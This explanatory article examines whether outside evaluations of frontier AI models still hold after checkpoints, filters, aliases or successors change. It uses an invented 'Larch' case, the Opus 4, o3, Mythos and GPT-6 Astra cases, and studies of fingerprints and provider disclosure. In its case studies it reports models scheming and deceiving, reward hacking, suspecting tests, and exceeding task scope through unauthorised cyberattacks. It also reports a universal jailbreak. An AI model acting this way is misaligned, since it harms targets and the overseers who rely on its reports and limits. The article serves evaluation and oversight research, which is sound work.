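# How far a third-party AI evaluation extends to later versions and successor models

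## What a third-party sign-off on an AI system is, and what it names

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing or review of an AI system by an organisation independent of the company that built it. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, give outside groups access before a release and cite the results in their release documents. Customers, insurers and regulators may then rely on those results for months. A sign-off is any outside finding that people treat as approval, such as a test report, an audit opinion or a certificate, even if its author did not intend it that way.

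An evaluator examines one AI system, in one configuration, at one time. Developers then continue to train the model, change the software around it, and eventually replace it. Whether the evaluator's findings still apply to the system customers use depends on what the evaluator tested and what has changed since.

### An invented case, March to September

In an invented example, a developer is preparing to sell a model called Larch. In March it sends an outside evaluator a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved before training ended. The evaluator runs the checkpoint behind the developer's safety filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, and gets working attack software out of it in three of 200 attempts. With the filter off, 60 of another 200 attempts succeed. The evaluator reports these results with the prompts, settings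 and dates. The March report is good evidence about one kind of misuse for that checkpoint in those two set-ups. It contains no evidence about biological weapons or about how well the developer guards its weights against theft, because the evaluator examined neither.

The developer trains the model for three more weeks and releases a later checkpoint in April, so customers never use the one the evaluator tested. The March figures remain accurate for the March checkpoint, but applying them to the released model requires arguing that three weeks of training on, say, document formatting would not have made the model much better at writing attack software or more willing to do it. That argument may well be sound, but only the developer can make it, because only the developer knows what the extra training contained.

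In June the developer replaces the safety filter with a cheaper one and keeps the same weights. The 3 in 200 figure measured the model and the old filter together, so it no longer describes the product. The 60 in 200 figure didn't depend on the filter, so it applies to the June product as much as it did to the April one.

In September the developer releases a new model, Larch 2, and redirects the name "larch" in its programming interface to the new model. A customer who wrote that name into its software in April now runs a model that no outsider has tested, even though the customer hasn't changed its code. The March report supports little more than a guess about how Larch 2 behaves, based on the two models being related. The evaluator can still use the report for comparison by repeating the same 400 attempts on Larch 2.

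The March report is as true in September as when the evaluator wrote it, but it has gradually become less applicable to the product.

### Who issues a sign-off, and about what

How much a reader can conclude from the March report also depends on what kind of document it is. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, divides the work into steps. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. A review of the results then leads to a decision on whether the object meets specified requirements. The last step is attestation, which means issuing a statement that the object meets them. A test report can stop after testing, but a certificate must include this statement because certification is by definition a third party's attestation about an object. Accreditation is also a third party's attestation,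 but about the body that does the assessing.

| Sign-off | Who issues it | What it is about | What it would name in the Larch case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | An evaluator or laboratory | Measured characteristics of the item tested | The March checkpoint, with and without its filter |
| Audit opinion | An auditor | Whether an organisation's claims, practices or systems hold up against criteria set beforehand | The developer's testing and release practice, or a particular claim about Larch |
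| Product certificate | A certification body | Whether a product meets specified requirements, within a stated scope | The versions of Larch that the certificate lists |
| Management-system certificate | A certification body | Whether an organisation runs a process as a standard requires | The developer's procedures, and no model at all |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Whether an evaluator is competent and impartial in specific activities | The evaluator |

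A management-system certificate covers how a company works, though it is easily misread as covering the company's products. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains that people most often associate certification with management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management, and that a similar programme exists for information security under ISO/IEC 27001. (IAF, a forum of accreditation bodies, ceased operations in January 2026.) A developer could keep its security certificate while replacing every model it sells. Accreditation is even less directly connected to the product, since an accredited laboratory may test Larch badly or not at all.

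Evaluation, verification and audit also differ, though news coverage and company statements often use the words loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim is true, for example that a training run used the amount of computing power the company stated. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which ends in an assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In the Larch case, the 400 attempts are an evaluation. If the evaluator had instead checked whether the developer ran the internal tests it advertises, that would have been verification. An audit might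 have included both, and would also have examined who at the company approves a change of filter.

ISO/IEC's definitions also distinguish verification from validation. Verification of a claim concerns events that have already happened or results already obtained, while validation applies to claims about an intended future use and confirms only that they are plausible. A customer who reads the March report to decide about September wants something closer to validation, which the evaluator did not supply.

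### Findings that readers take for approvals

Most outside work on frontier models ends with findings rather than approval. Approval needs a requirement, and a result such as "3 in 200" is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes its members' current practice as emerging, with no prescribed standards yet. It says an outside assessment may confirm the developer's own work, test a safety claim with different methods, or provide expertise and staff that the developer lacks. In each role, the assessment complements the company's internal process and does not replace it.

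The decision to release therefore stays with the developer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test, fix the problems they find, and test again before deciding whether to release. The gap between March and April in the invented case is a normal result of evaluation, because a useful finding gives the developer a reason to change the system. Unless the evaluator also takes part in the last round of testing, the published finding is about a model that the developer has since changed.

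Readers may understandably mistake an evaluation for approval, because the evaluator's name appears in a release document, on release day, beside the developer's own case for releasing. Official language adds to the confusion. On September 29, 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document in which, NPR reports, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", wording that does not distinguish between the two roles.

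Financial auditors call the resulting misunderstanding the "expectations gap", a term Brundage and colleagues borrow. It is the gap between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more modest task that auditors actually perform. For AI, the evidence of such a gap is so far indirect. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) observes that regulators, researchers and the companies that build on AI models increasingly use published evaluations as evidence about how systems behave. This does not show that anyone mistakes the evaluations for approvals, but using an evaluation as evidence about a product does assume that the product is the system that was evaluated.

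### What the name refers to

Six terms distinguish the things a sign-off can refer to. A version, the broadest term, is any release or revision that a developer distinguishes by name or number. A checkpoint, as in the Larch case, is a set of saved weights from one point in training, and it may never be released to the public. A snapshot is a version that a provider offers under a fixed identifier, often with a date in it, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. A successor is a separately released model that replaces or follows an evaluated one, usually in the same product line. The configuration is everything that shapes the system's behaviour: weights, system prompt, filters, tools, settings and serving software.

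OpenAI's API *Changelog* has examples of most of these. gpt-5.6 is an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol. chat-latest is also an alias, and OpenAI updated the snapshot behind it in June, August and October 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, a week later.

Companies name models differently, so the form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to one fixed version. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes every Claude model ID as a pinned snapshot, including the undated IDs used since the Claude 4.6 generation, which look like aliases to an outsider. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the underlying model stays the same for as long as the ID exists, but this guarantee excludes the convenience aliases for some earlier models.

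A constant model is still only one part of a configuration. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes that a provider can make after release by where in the system they occur:

- In the model, the provider can alter the weights by further training, substitute a smaller model trained to imitate the original (distillation), or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power (quantization).
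- In the system around the model, it can revise the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation), the safety classifiers, the retrieval component that fetches documents, the model's access to tools, the routing rules that pick a model for each request, the computing budget for an answer, or the tokenizer that cuts text into the units a model reads.
- At the surface, the chatbot may behave differently from the programming interface, and the provider may switch models in the middle of a session.

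Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also count hardware and serving code as part of a configuration, because they include any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. The company that hosts the model matters for the same reason. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own interface does not apply that filter.

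Such changes can make a finding out of date even when they are neither secret nor harmful. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models took in images, without changing the models' names. Results improved on visual tasks, including computer use, where a model operates software by looking at the screen. OpenAI advised customers who rely on image inputs to rerun their evaluations. If an outside evaluator had measured the models' skill at computer use on September 23, the result would have been too low for the models on sale after the fix.

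Published evaluations seldom identify exactly which version of a model was tested. Of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Anthropic named the snapshot it had evaluated. They give it only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but the resulting figure does not describe any single product. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the safety document published with that model, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not link these names to the dated snapshots offered through the company's interface.

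### Three separate questions

A reader of an old sign-off needs to know whether the system in use is the one the evaluator tested. If it is not, the reader also needs to know whether the evidence still applies and who has the duty or power to decide that.

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the question of sameness by treating a public name *i* as resolving to a configuration *s* in a context *c*, which may include the time, user, region and account type: *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s*. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if it resolves to the same configuration in all of them. A safety claim is "bound" if its name resolves to some configuration and is stable over the contexts in which people intend to use the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound", and although it may be true of some system, a later reader cannot tell which one. A claim about "larch" meant to hold from April to September is unbound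 if the name resolves to one configuration in April, another in June and a third in September, as it does here. This separates two easily confused complaints, that an evaluator got the answer wrong and that nobody can tell which system the answer was about.

Old evidence can still be useful after a system fails the test of sameness. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, ties each piece of evidence to the configuration, conditions and period that produced it, and has the evaluator record which components the evidence depends on. A change then affects only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Some evidence still stands, some needs a person to confirm that it holds, and some must be replaced by new tests. The June filter change fits this scheme because the evaluator had measured the model with and without the filter. If the evaluator had reported only the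 combined figure, none of the evidence could have been reused. Record-keeping cannot remove a further limit, which exists even before the developer changes anything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test.

Who decides whether a sign-off still applies depends on the kind of sign-off. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it, and can repeat its checks at intervals to keep it valid, which is called surveillance. A test report comes with no such process. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach explicit conditions to their findings and to retire those findings automatically once a key condition fails. Without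 a similar arrangement, the engineer who replaced Larch's filter in June may have been the only person who knew there was a decision to make.

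## What outside evaluators of frontier models test, and how they limit their findings

Pre-release evaluations of real frontier models resemble the March test of Larch. The developer usually supplies an unfinished version, the evaluator often switches some safeguards off, and the published findings come with limits that readers can easily miss. Four organisations did most of the work discussed here. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from its overseers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research organisation, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart.

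### What the evaluator receives, and for how long

OpenAI has given outside groups early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, evaluators also received some of OpenAI's own test results, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Groups studying cyber and biological risks tested the model with and without its safety mitigations. Biology experts tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI does not sell and had trained to answer any request, however harmful.

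Some outside reviewers assess a developer's method without running the model. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it estimated how much harm an attacker could do if they trained the model further. It asked outsiders to criticise its method rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat them. Approval of a method can extend to later models that the developer tests the same way, but it includes no measurements of those models.

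Evaluators get widely varying amounts of time with a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in their own software and rerun tests that gave surprising results. A short evaluation that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence than a longer one that the capability is absent, both in the checkpoint tested and in anything the developer builds from it.

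Evaluators without early access test the product that customers use. Its filters can hide the model's capabilities, and limits on requests can leave evaluators with too few results for a reliable estimate.

Publication depends partly on the developer. OpenAI reviews outside reports for confidentiality and accuracy before publication, and says payment never depends on the results. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential, and define such models to include "versions and snapshots thereof" that the public cannot use on the proposed publication date. An evaluator therefore needs OpenAI's written approval to publish a comparison between a released model and a checkpoint that was never made public, even after the released model launches.

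Once a model is released, the evaluator can buy access to it like anyone else, but may have lost access to the checkpoint it tested. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, both of which are often hard to get.

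### Whether any of them approves a model

None of the four organisations presents its work as permission to release a model. The British government's 2023 paper introducing AISI stated that the institute is not a regulator. AISI's 2026 *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as evaluating and understanding frontier models' capabilities and identifying potential risks before they reach the public.

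METR has come closest to a favourable judgement. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by three specific routes: speeding up AI research, surviving and copying itself outside human control, and sabotaging AI companies. In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, METR also judged that models OpenAI might develop in the following six months were unlikely to pose serious risks by the first two routes, unless progress ran well ahead of the trend. Evaluators rarely extend a finding to successors in this way. Later readers can check whether the six months have passed and whether progress ran well ahead of the trend.

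Most limits that evaluators place on their findings concern the measurement. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who compares a successor's score with the figure that was scored differently could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between models.

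Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to withhold it or remove its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But Apollo found clear signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the test samples and none of the comparison samples. The good scores are therefore weaker evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

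CAISI and AISI titled their joint study of Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, "Preliminary Assessment". According to AISI's summary, the study found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. This comparison can go out of date when either Kimi K3 or the American models change. Kimi K3 is easier to preserve, because anyone who keeps a copy of its weights can test the same model again.

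### Claude Opus 4: a warning about an early snapshot

In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, inside the company or to customers, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version. According to the card, the early snapshot was too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt. The company traced part of this to a training dataset it had left out by mistake, and changed the training of later snapshots.

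Anthropic said that, for logistical reasons, it had not repeated Apollo's exact assessments on newer snapshots. It concluded from its own tests that the final model did not show the behaviour in a similarly severe form. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported covert rule-breaking by several companies' models, including the released version of Opus 4. Because they used new scenarios, their results cannot show how much of the original problem Anthropic's changes removed.

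Apollo's warning was not a finding about the released Opus 4, nor would a clean result have been. But it did give customers a good reason to ask for the same tests to be repeated. Anthropic's explanation was plausible, but Anthropic had an interest in the release.

### OpenAI's o3: a different model, test set and computing budget

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created the problems, measured its score at about 10%. At least three things had changed between the two results.

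Epoch used 290 problems and suggested that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. A quarter of that set, the December model's score, is 45 problems. If the larger set kept all the earlier problems, the model would have scored about 16% even if it had failed every added one, so the change of problems cannot by itself explain a fall to 10%.

The amount of computation also differed, as OpenAI's headline figure came from a setting that let the model use a great deal of it on each problem. The news site TechCrunch reported that the December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's later result. Epoch added that OpenAI might have used more capable software around the model.

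The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much this change contributed to the gap, because that would require running both models on the same problems with the same computing budget, and OpenAI never released the December version. Computing budget may explain most of the gap, in which case the December score reflected a way of running o3 that OpenAI did not offer customers.

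### Mythos Preview: two checkpoints under one name

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators measure whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. In May 2026, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about a month after the model's launch. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the newer checkpoint completed a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

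The earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, which could not open AISI's page to confirm the figures. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show how much of the difference between 3 and 6 completions is due to chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that April's result understated the later checkpoint's ability, assuming AISI tested both checkpoints under similar conditions.

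Those conditions can change a score substantially. OpenAI cites another AISI range evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A reader given only the name "Mythos Preview" and a score would not know which checkpoint or token budget produced it.

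### GPT-6 Astra: a test with the cyber classifiers off

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, and switched off the cyber classifiers, OpenAI's filters for blocking harmful cyber activity. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Another AI system simulated every target, so the model touched no real ones.

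Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state plainly what was in scope.

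The result is good evidence of how Astra behaves without the safeguards that AISI had removed. In these scenarios, it overstepped its task more often than its two predecessors. Customers use Astra with those safeguards in place, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate for the public product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for an outside customer. AISI acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this kind of behaviour, but the test doesn't measure how often they succeed.

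The figure also does not describe ordinary use. AISI built its scenarios around a kind of failure seen in earlier incidents, and most customers do not ask Astra to complete a cyber evaluation. Astra often asked for permission before acting, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as consent. It might have acted differently if a person had said no. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thinks Astra could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

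OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. The Astra system card reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. AISI's and OpenAI's findings are compatible if Astra behaves better across a wide range of work but worse in the situation AISI examined. It is therefore too broad to summarise either finding as showing that Astra is "better aligned than its predecessor".

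In December 2026 AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a harder cyber range named Zero Energy. The tests ran with safeguards disabled, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete it in any run.

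Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error made the range easier by giving the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Yet AISI also described the results as the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both can be true, since the models may be capable of more than this range required, but the runs do not prove that either model could break into such a network from outside. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

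### Why evaluators test early and unprotected versions

An evaluator who waits for the final model can report problems only when they are hard to fix. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 was useful because Apollo tested an early snapshot, when Anthropic still had time to change the training.

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows how it would behave if they failed, which they sometimes do. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts, in their evaluation of GPT-5.5, found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Developers have the same reason to test without safeguards. The safety benchmarks in the Astra system card leave out the system-level safeguards because OpenAI wants the underlying model to meet its standard too.

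A result measured without filters also still applies after the filters change, as the 60 in 200 figure did in the Larch case. It applies less reliably after further training, which can make the model more capable and turn an earlier upper limit into an underestimate. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint seems to be an example.

Both customers and cyber defenders read these reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that the models in the Zero Energy test lacked the safeguards found in public versions, according to TRT Haber. It still urged organisations to reassess their defences and said that cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. A test without safeguards is more informative for defenders than a test of the product, because they have to plan for attackers who get round the safeguards or use another model without them.

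Such tests carry risks. In 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation while AISI was testing models under what its incident report calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some filters disabled. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs and that neither model involved was on sale in the configuration tested. A full simulation, as in the Astra test, removes that danger but gives the model more opportunity to detect that its environment isn't real.

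A test with the safeguards off cannot show whether they work, so a developer who relies on them needs a second test with them on. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members divide their own testing in a similar way, first assessing what a model can do and then, if it crosses a threshold, how well the mitigations work.

### What a report has to state

In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to begin with the claim they are testing. Testing a claim about capability requires the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably employ, and testing a claim about safeguards requires the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. Evaluators comparing two models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. OpenAI particularly emphasizes the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let a model work through a long task), and a weak harness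 can make a capable model look harmless.

OpenAI has an interest in the guidance, which covers tests of its own products and asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. The advice is still sound. Its example of good practice is METR, which reported its move to new testing software and re-evaluated models under the new set-up. Without that step, METR's readers could not have known whether a successor scored higher because it was a better model or because the test had changed.

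The guidance defines configuration as the "exact tested system and evaluation conditions, beyond the model name". It sets no rule for how to treat a finding when the configuration changes. A reader would need the items below to apply a report to a later version.

| What the reader needs | Whether OpenAI's guidance lists it | Why it matters after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model, reasoning setting, tools and harness | Yes | A later test can reproduce the set-up |
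| Safeguards during the test | Yes | A change of filter affects only results that included the filter |
| Budget and number of attempts | Yes | A larger budget can look like a better model |
| Checks for reward hacking and awareness of testing | Yes | A successor may cheat or suspect a test more often |
| Checkpoint or snapshot identifier | Not by name | Two checkpoints can share one public name |
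| Differences between the tested and released versions | No | The reader can judge whether the result describes the product |
| Changes that would end the finding's validity | No | The reader knows when to ask for a new test |

Evaluators can supply the first five items themselves if the developer tells them which checkpoint they have. Only the developer can supply the sixth, but OpenAI exempts details that would compromise security or confidentiality, and those could easily include a commercial model's later training.

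The guidance also explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment or a model's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. AISI's September test of Astra and Apollo's tests of Opus 4 were both of this type, so OpenAI gives the least help with interpreting the findings most likely to alarm a customer.

AEF-1, a standard published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This requirement concerns the system under test, so thorough access to an early checkpoint would satisfy it without entitling the evaluator to see the release or any later version.

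Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. They suggest that the lowest, in which the evaluator can only query the model and receives minimal information about it, might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. The higher levels, with access to the model's internal workings, are for significant jumps in capability. The proposal would save effort on small changes, but somebody must first decide that an update is minor, and an evaluator who can only query the model would have difficulty checking that decision.

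## How to tell whether the deployed model is the one that was evaluated

Before applying an evaluation to a deployed model, a customer has to know whether the evaluator tested that same system. The standard way to check this for conventional software is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. A firmware audit includes the hash of the file tested, and anyone with a copy can recompute it and compare. Hosted AI models have no equivalent check. The provider combines weights, prompts, filters and serving software when a request arrives, and the customer sees little more than a name and an answer.

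### When a claim is bound to a system

Ristea and Mavroudis split the claim "this model has property P" into two assertions. The first is that an evaluator examined some configuration and found P. The second is that people who later use the model's name reach that same configuration. A claim is bound when the second assertion holds for every intended use of the claim. A name may keep pointing to the same configuration for a week but not for a year, so a claim can be bound for one use but not another.

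A file hash meets this condition because any change to the file changes the hash. A claim about the weights with a particular hash therefore refers to the same weights on any computer and in any year. But a hash identifies only a file. In the Larch example, a hash of the March checkpoint would be enough to identify what produced the 60 in 200 figure, but not the 3 in 200 figure, which also depended on the safety filter.

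A dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is stable only if the provider keeps its promise not to change it. Even if the weights stay the same, a new system prompt or filter can change how often the product refuses harmful requests, so an earlier finding about refusals may no longer apply. Snapshots are also retired, sometimes on different dates on different services. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services in February 2026, but Google Cloud had scheduled a later shutdown (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026, *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*). For a time, an evaluator could repeat a test of that model on Google Cloud but not on Anthropic's own services.

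A provider can redirect an alias to a different model without changing the name. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A claim about deepseek-chat therefore applied to the model under that name only until the next release. Because DeepSeek published its release history, a reader who knows the date of an evaluation can still work out which version was tested and apply the claim to that version.

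It can become unclear whether an evaluation's findings apply to the deployed model even when no one intends to deceive. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing the model's name. Users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable, and the company reversed the update within four days. Researchers who had tested the model a few days before the update could not know whether their findings still applied.

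### Two months of OpenAI's system fingerprints

An older OpenAI interface returns a field named system_fingerprint with each response. OpenAI says the field identifies the configuration that served the request, and has advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to six model names in batches of 100 identical requests, all from one American account. They held every customer-controlled setting constant and collected 69,600 observations, 11,600 for each name.

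| Model name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

No fingerprint appeared in more than 18.8% of the responses for any model name, so two random responses for the same name would have had different fingerprints more than 80% of the time. A customer who followed OpenAI's advice would have had to treat all these models as constantly changing.

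Ristea and Mavroudis found that serving metadata changes, but they counted fingerprints and did not compare the models' answers, so their study does not by itself show that behaviour changes. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint field encodes, so a new value might reflect different weights or only a different type of processor. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated snapshots do not point to the same configuration consistently enough to serve as references. But their definition of instability requires materially different configurations, which the fingerprints cannot establish. The narrower conclusion that the field is unusable as a reference is well supported.

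The fingerprints contain some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation, while the May and November snapshots shared none with any other model name. But OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and omits it from its newer Responses interface.

### What nine providers disclose

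Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, uses 29 questions to assess whether companies tell the public enough to follow changes to a deployed model. The questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and the link between safety evaluations and the versions on sale. Nine companies that sell access to their own models scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere and AI21, so their maximum was 35. Cohere's 22 points put it slightly ahead of OpenAI in percentage terms.

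All nine providers include version identifiers in their model names and seven publish safety figures, but none offered a public way to match an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it. An API response may state a dated model name, but the provider fills in that name, and an outsider cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it are the ones the evaluator tested. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated snapshot it is running.

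One person scored all the companies and recorded a source, date and quoted passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar evidence had been treated alike, but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed. The published results are also slightly inconsistent, giving both three and four as the number of companies whose changelogs describe changes in behaviour. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little.

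The finding that no company links responses to evaluations is more reliable than the totals, because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and system-card appendices for counterexamples and found only near misses. But the finding covers only public disclosure, so a company with perfect internal records could still score zero on this question.

### Published hashes for open weights

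When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can compute a hash of the files. Matching hashes prove that two copies are identical, and the check takes almost no effort. An evaluator who includes the hash in a report shows readers exactly which weights the findings concern.

A mismatched hash shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. For example, storing the weights at lower precision changes the hash, even if the model performs almost as well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a general-knowledge test and an 8-bit version scored 77.84%.

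A larger problem is that most customers of a hosting service never see the model file. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) for four of Meta's Llama models (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). The answers from 11 endpoints differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The hosts may have changed their practices since then, but the result shows that publishing weights does not ensure that hosts serve them unaltered.

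Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosting companies. One of them, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample, and they take Replicate's system as evidence that the obstacle elsewhere is not technical. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, because they cannot compute the hash on Replicate's machines. They would have the same problem if a developer published a hash of weights that it kept secret.

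### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation uses hardware to provide evidence of what is running. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated zone of the processor, and commits to particular weights and a serving configuration at start-up. The hardware ties a signing key to that commitment, and the provider signs the model's answers with the key. A customer can then verify, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from a particular configuration. If the provider changes the configuration, the attestation report changes too.

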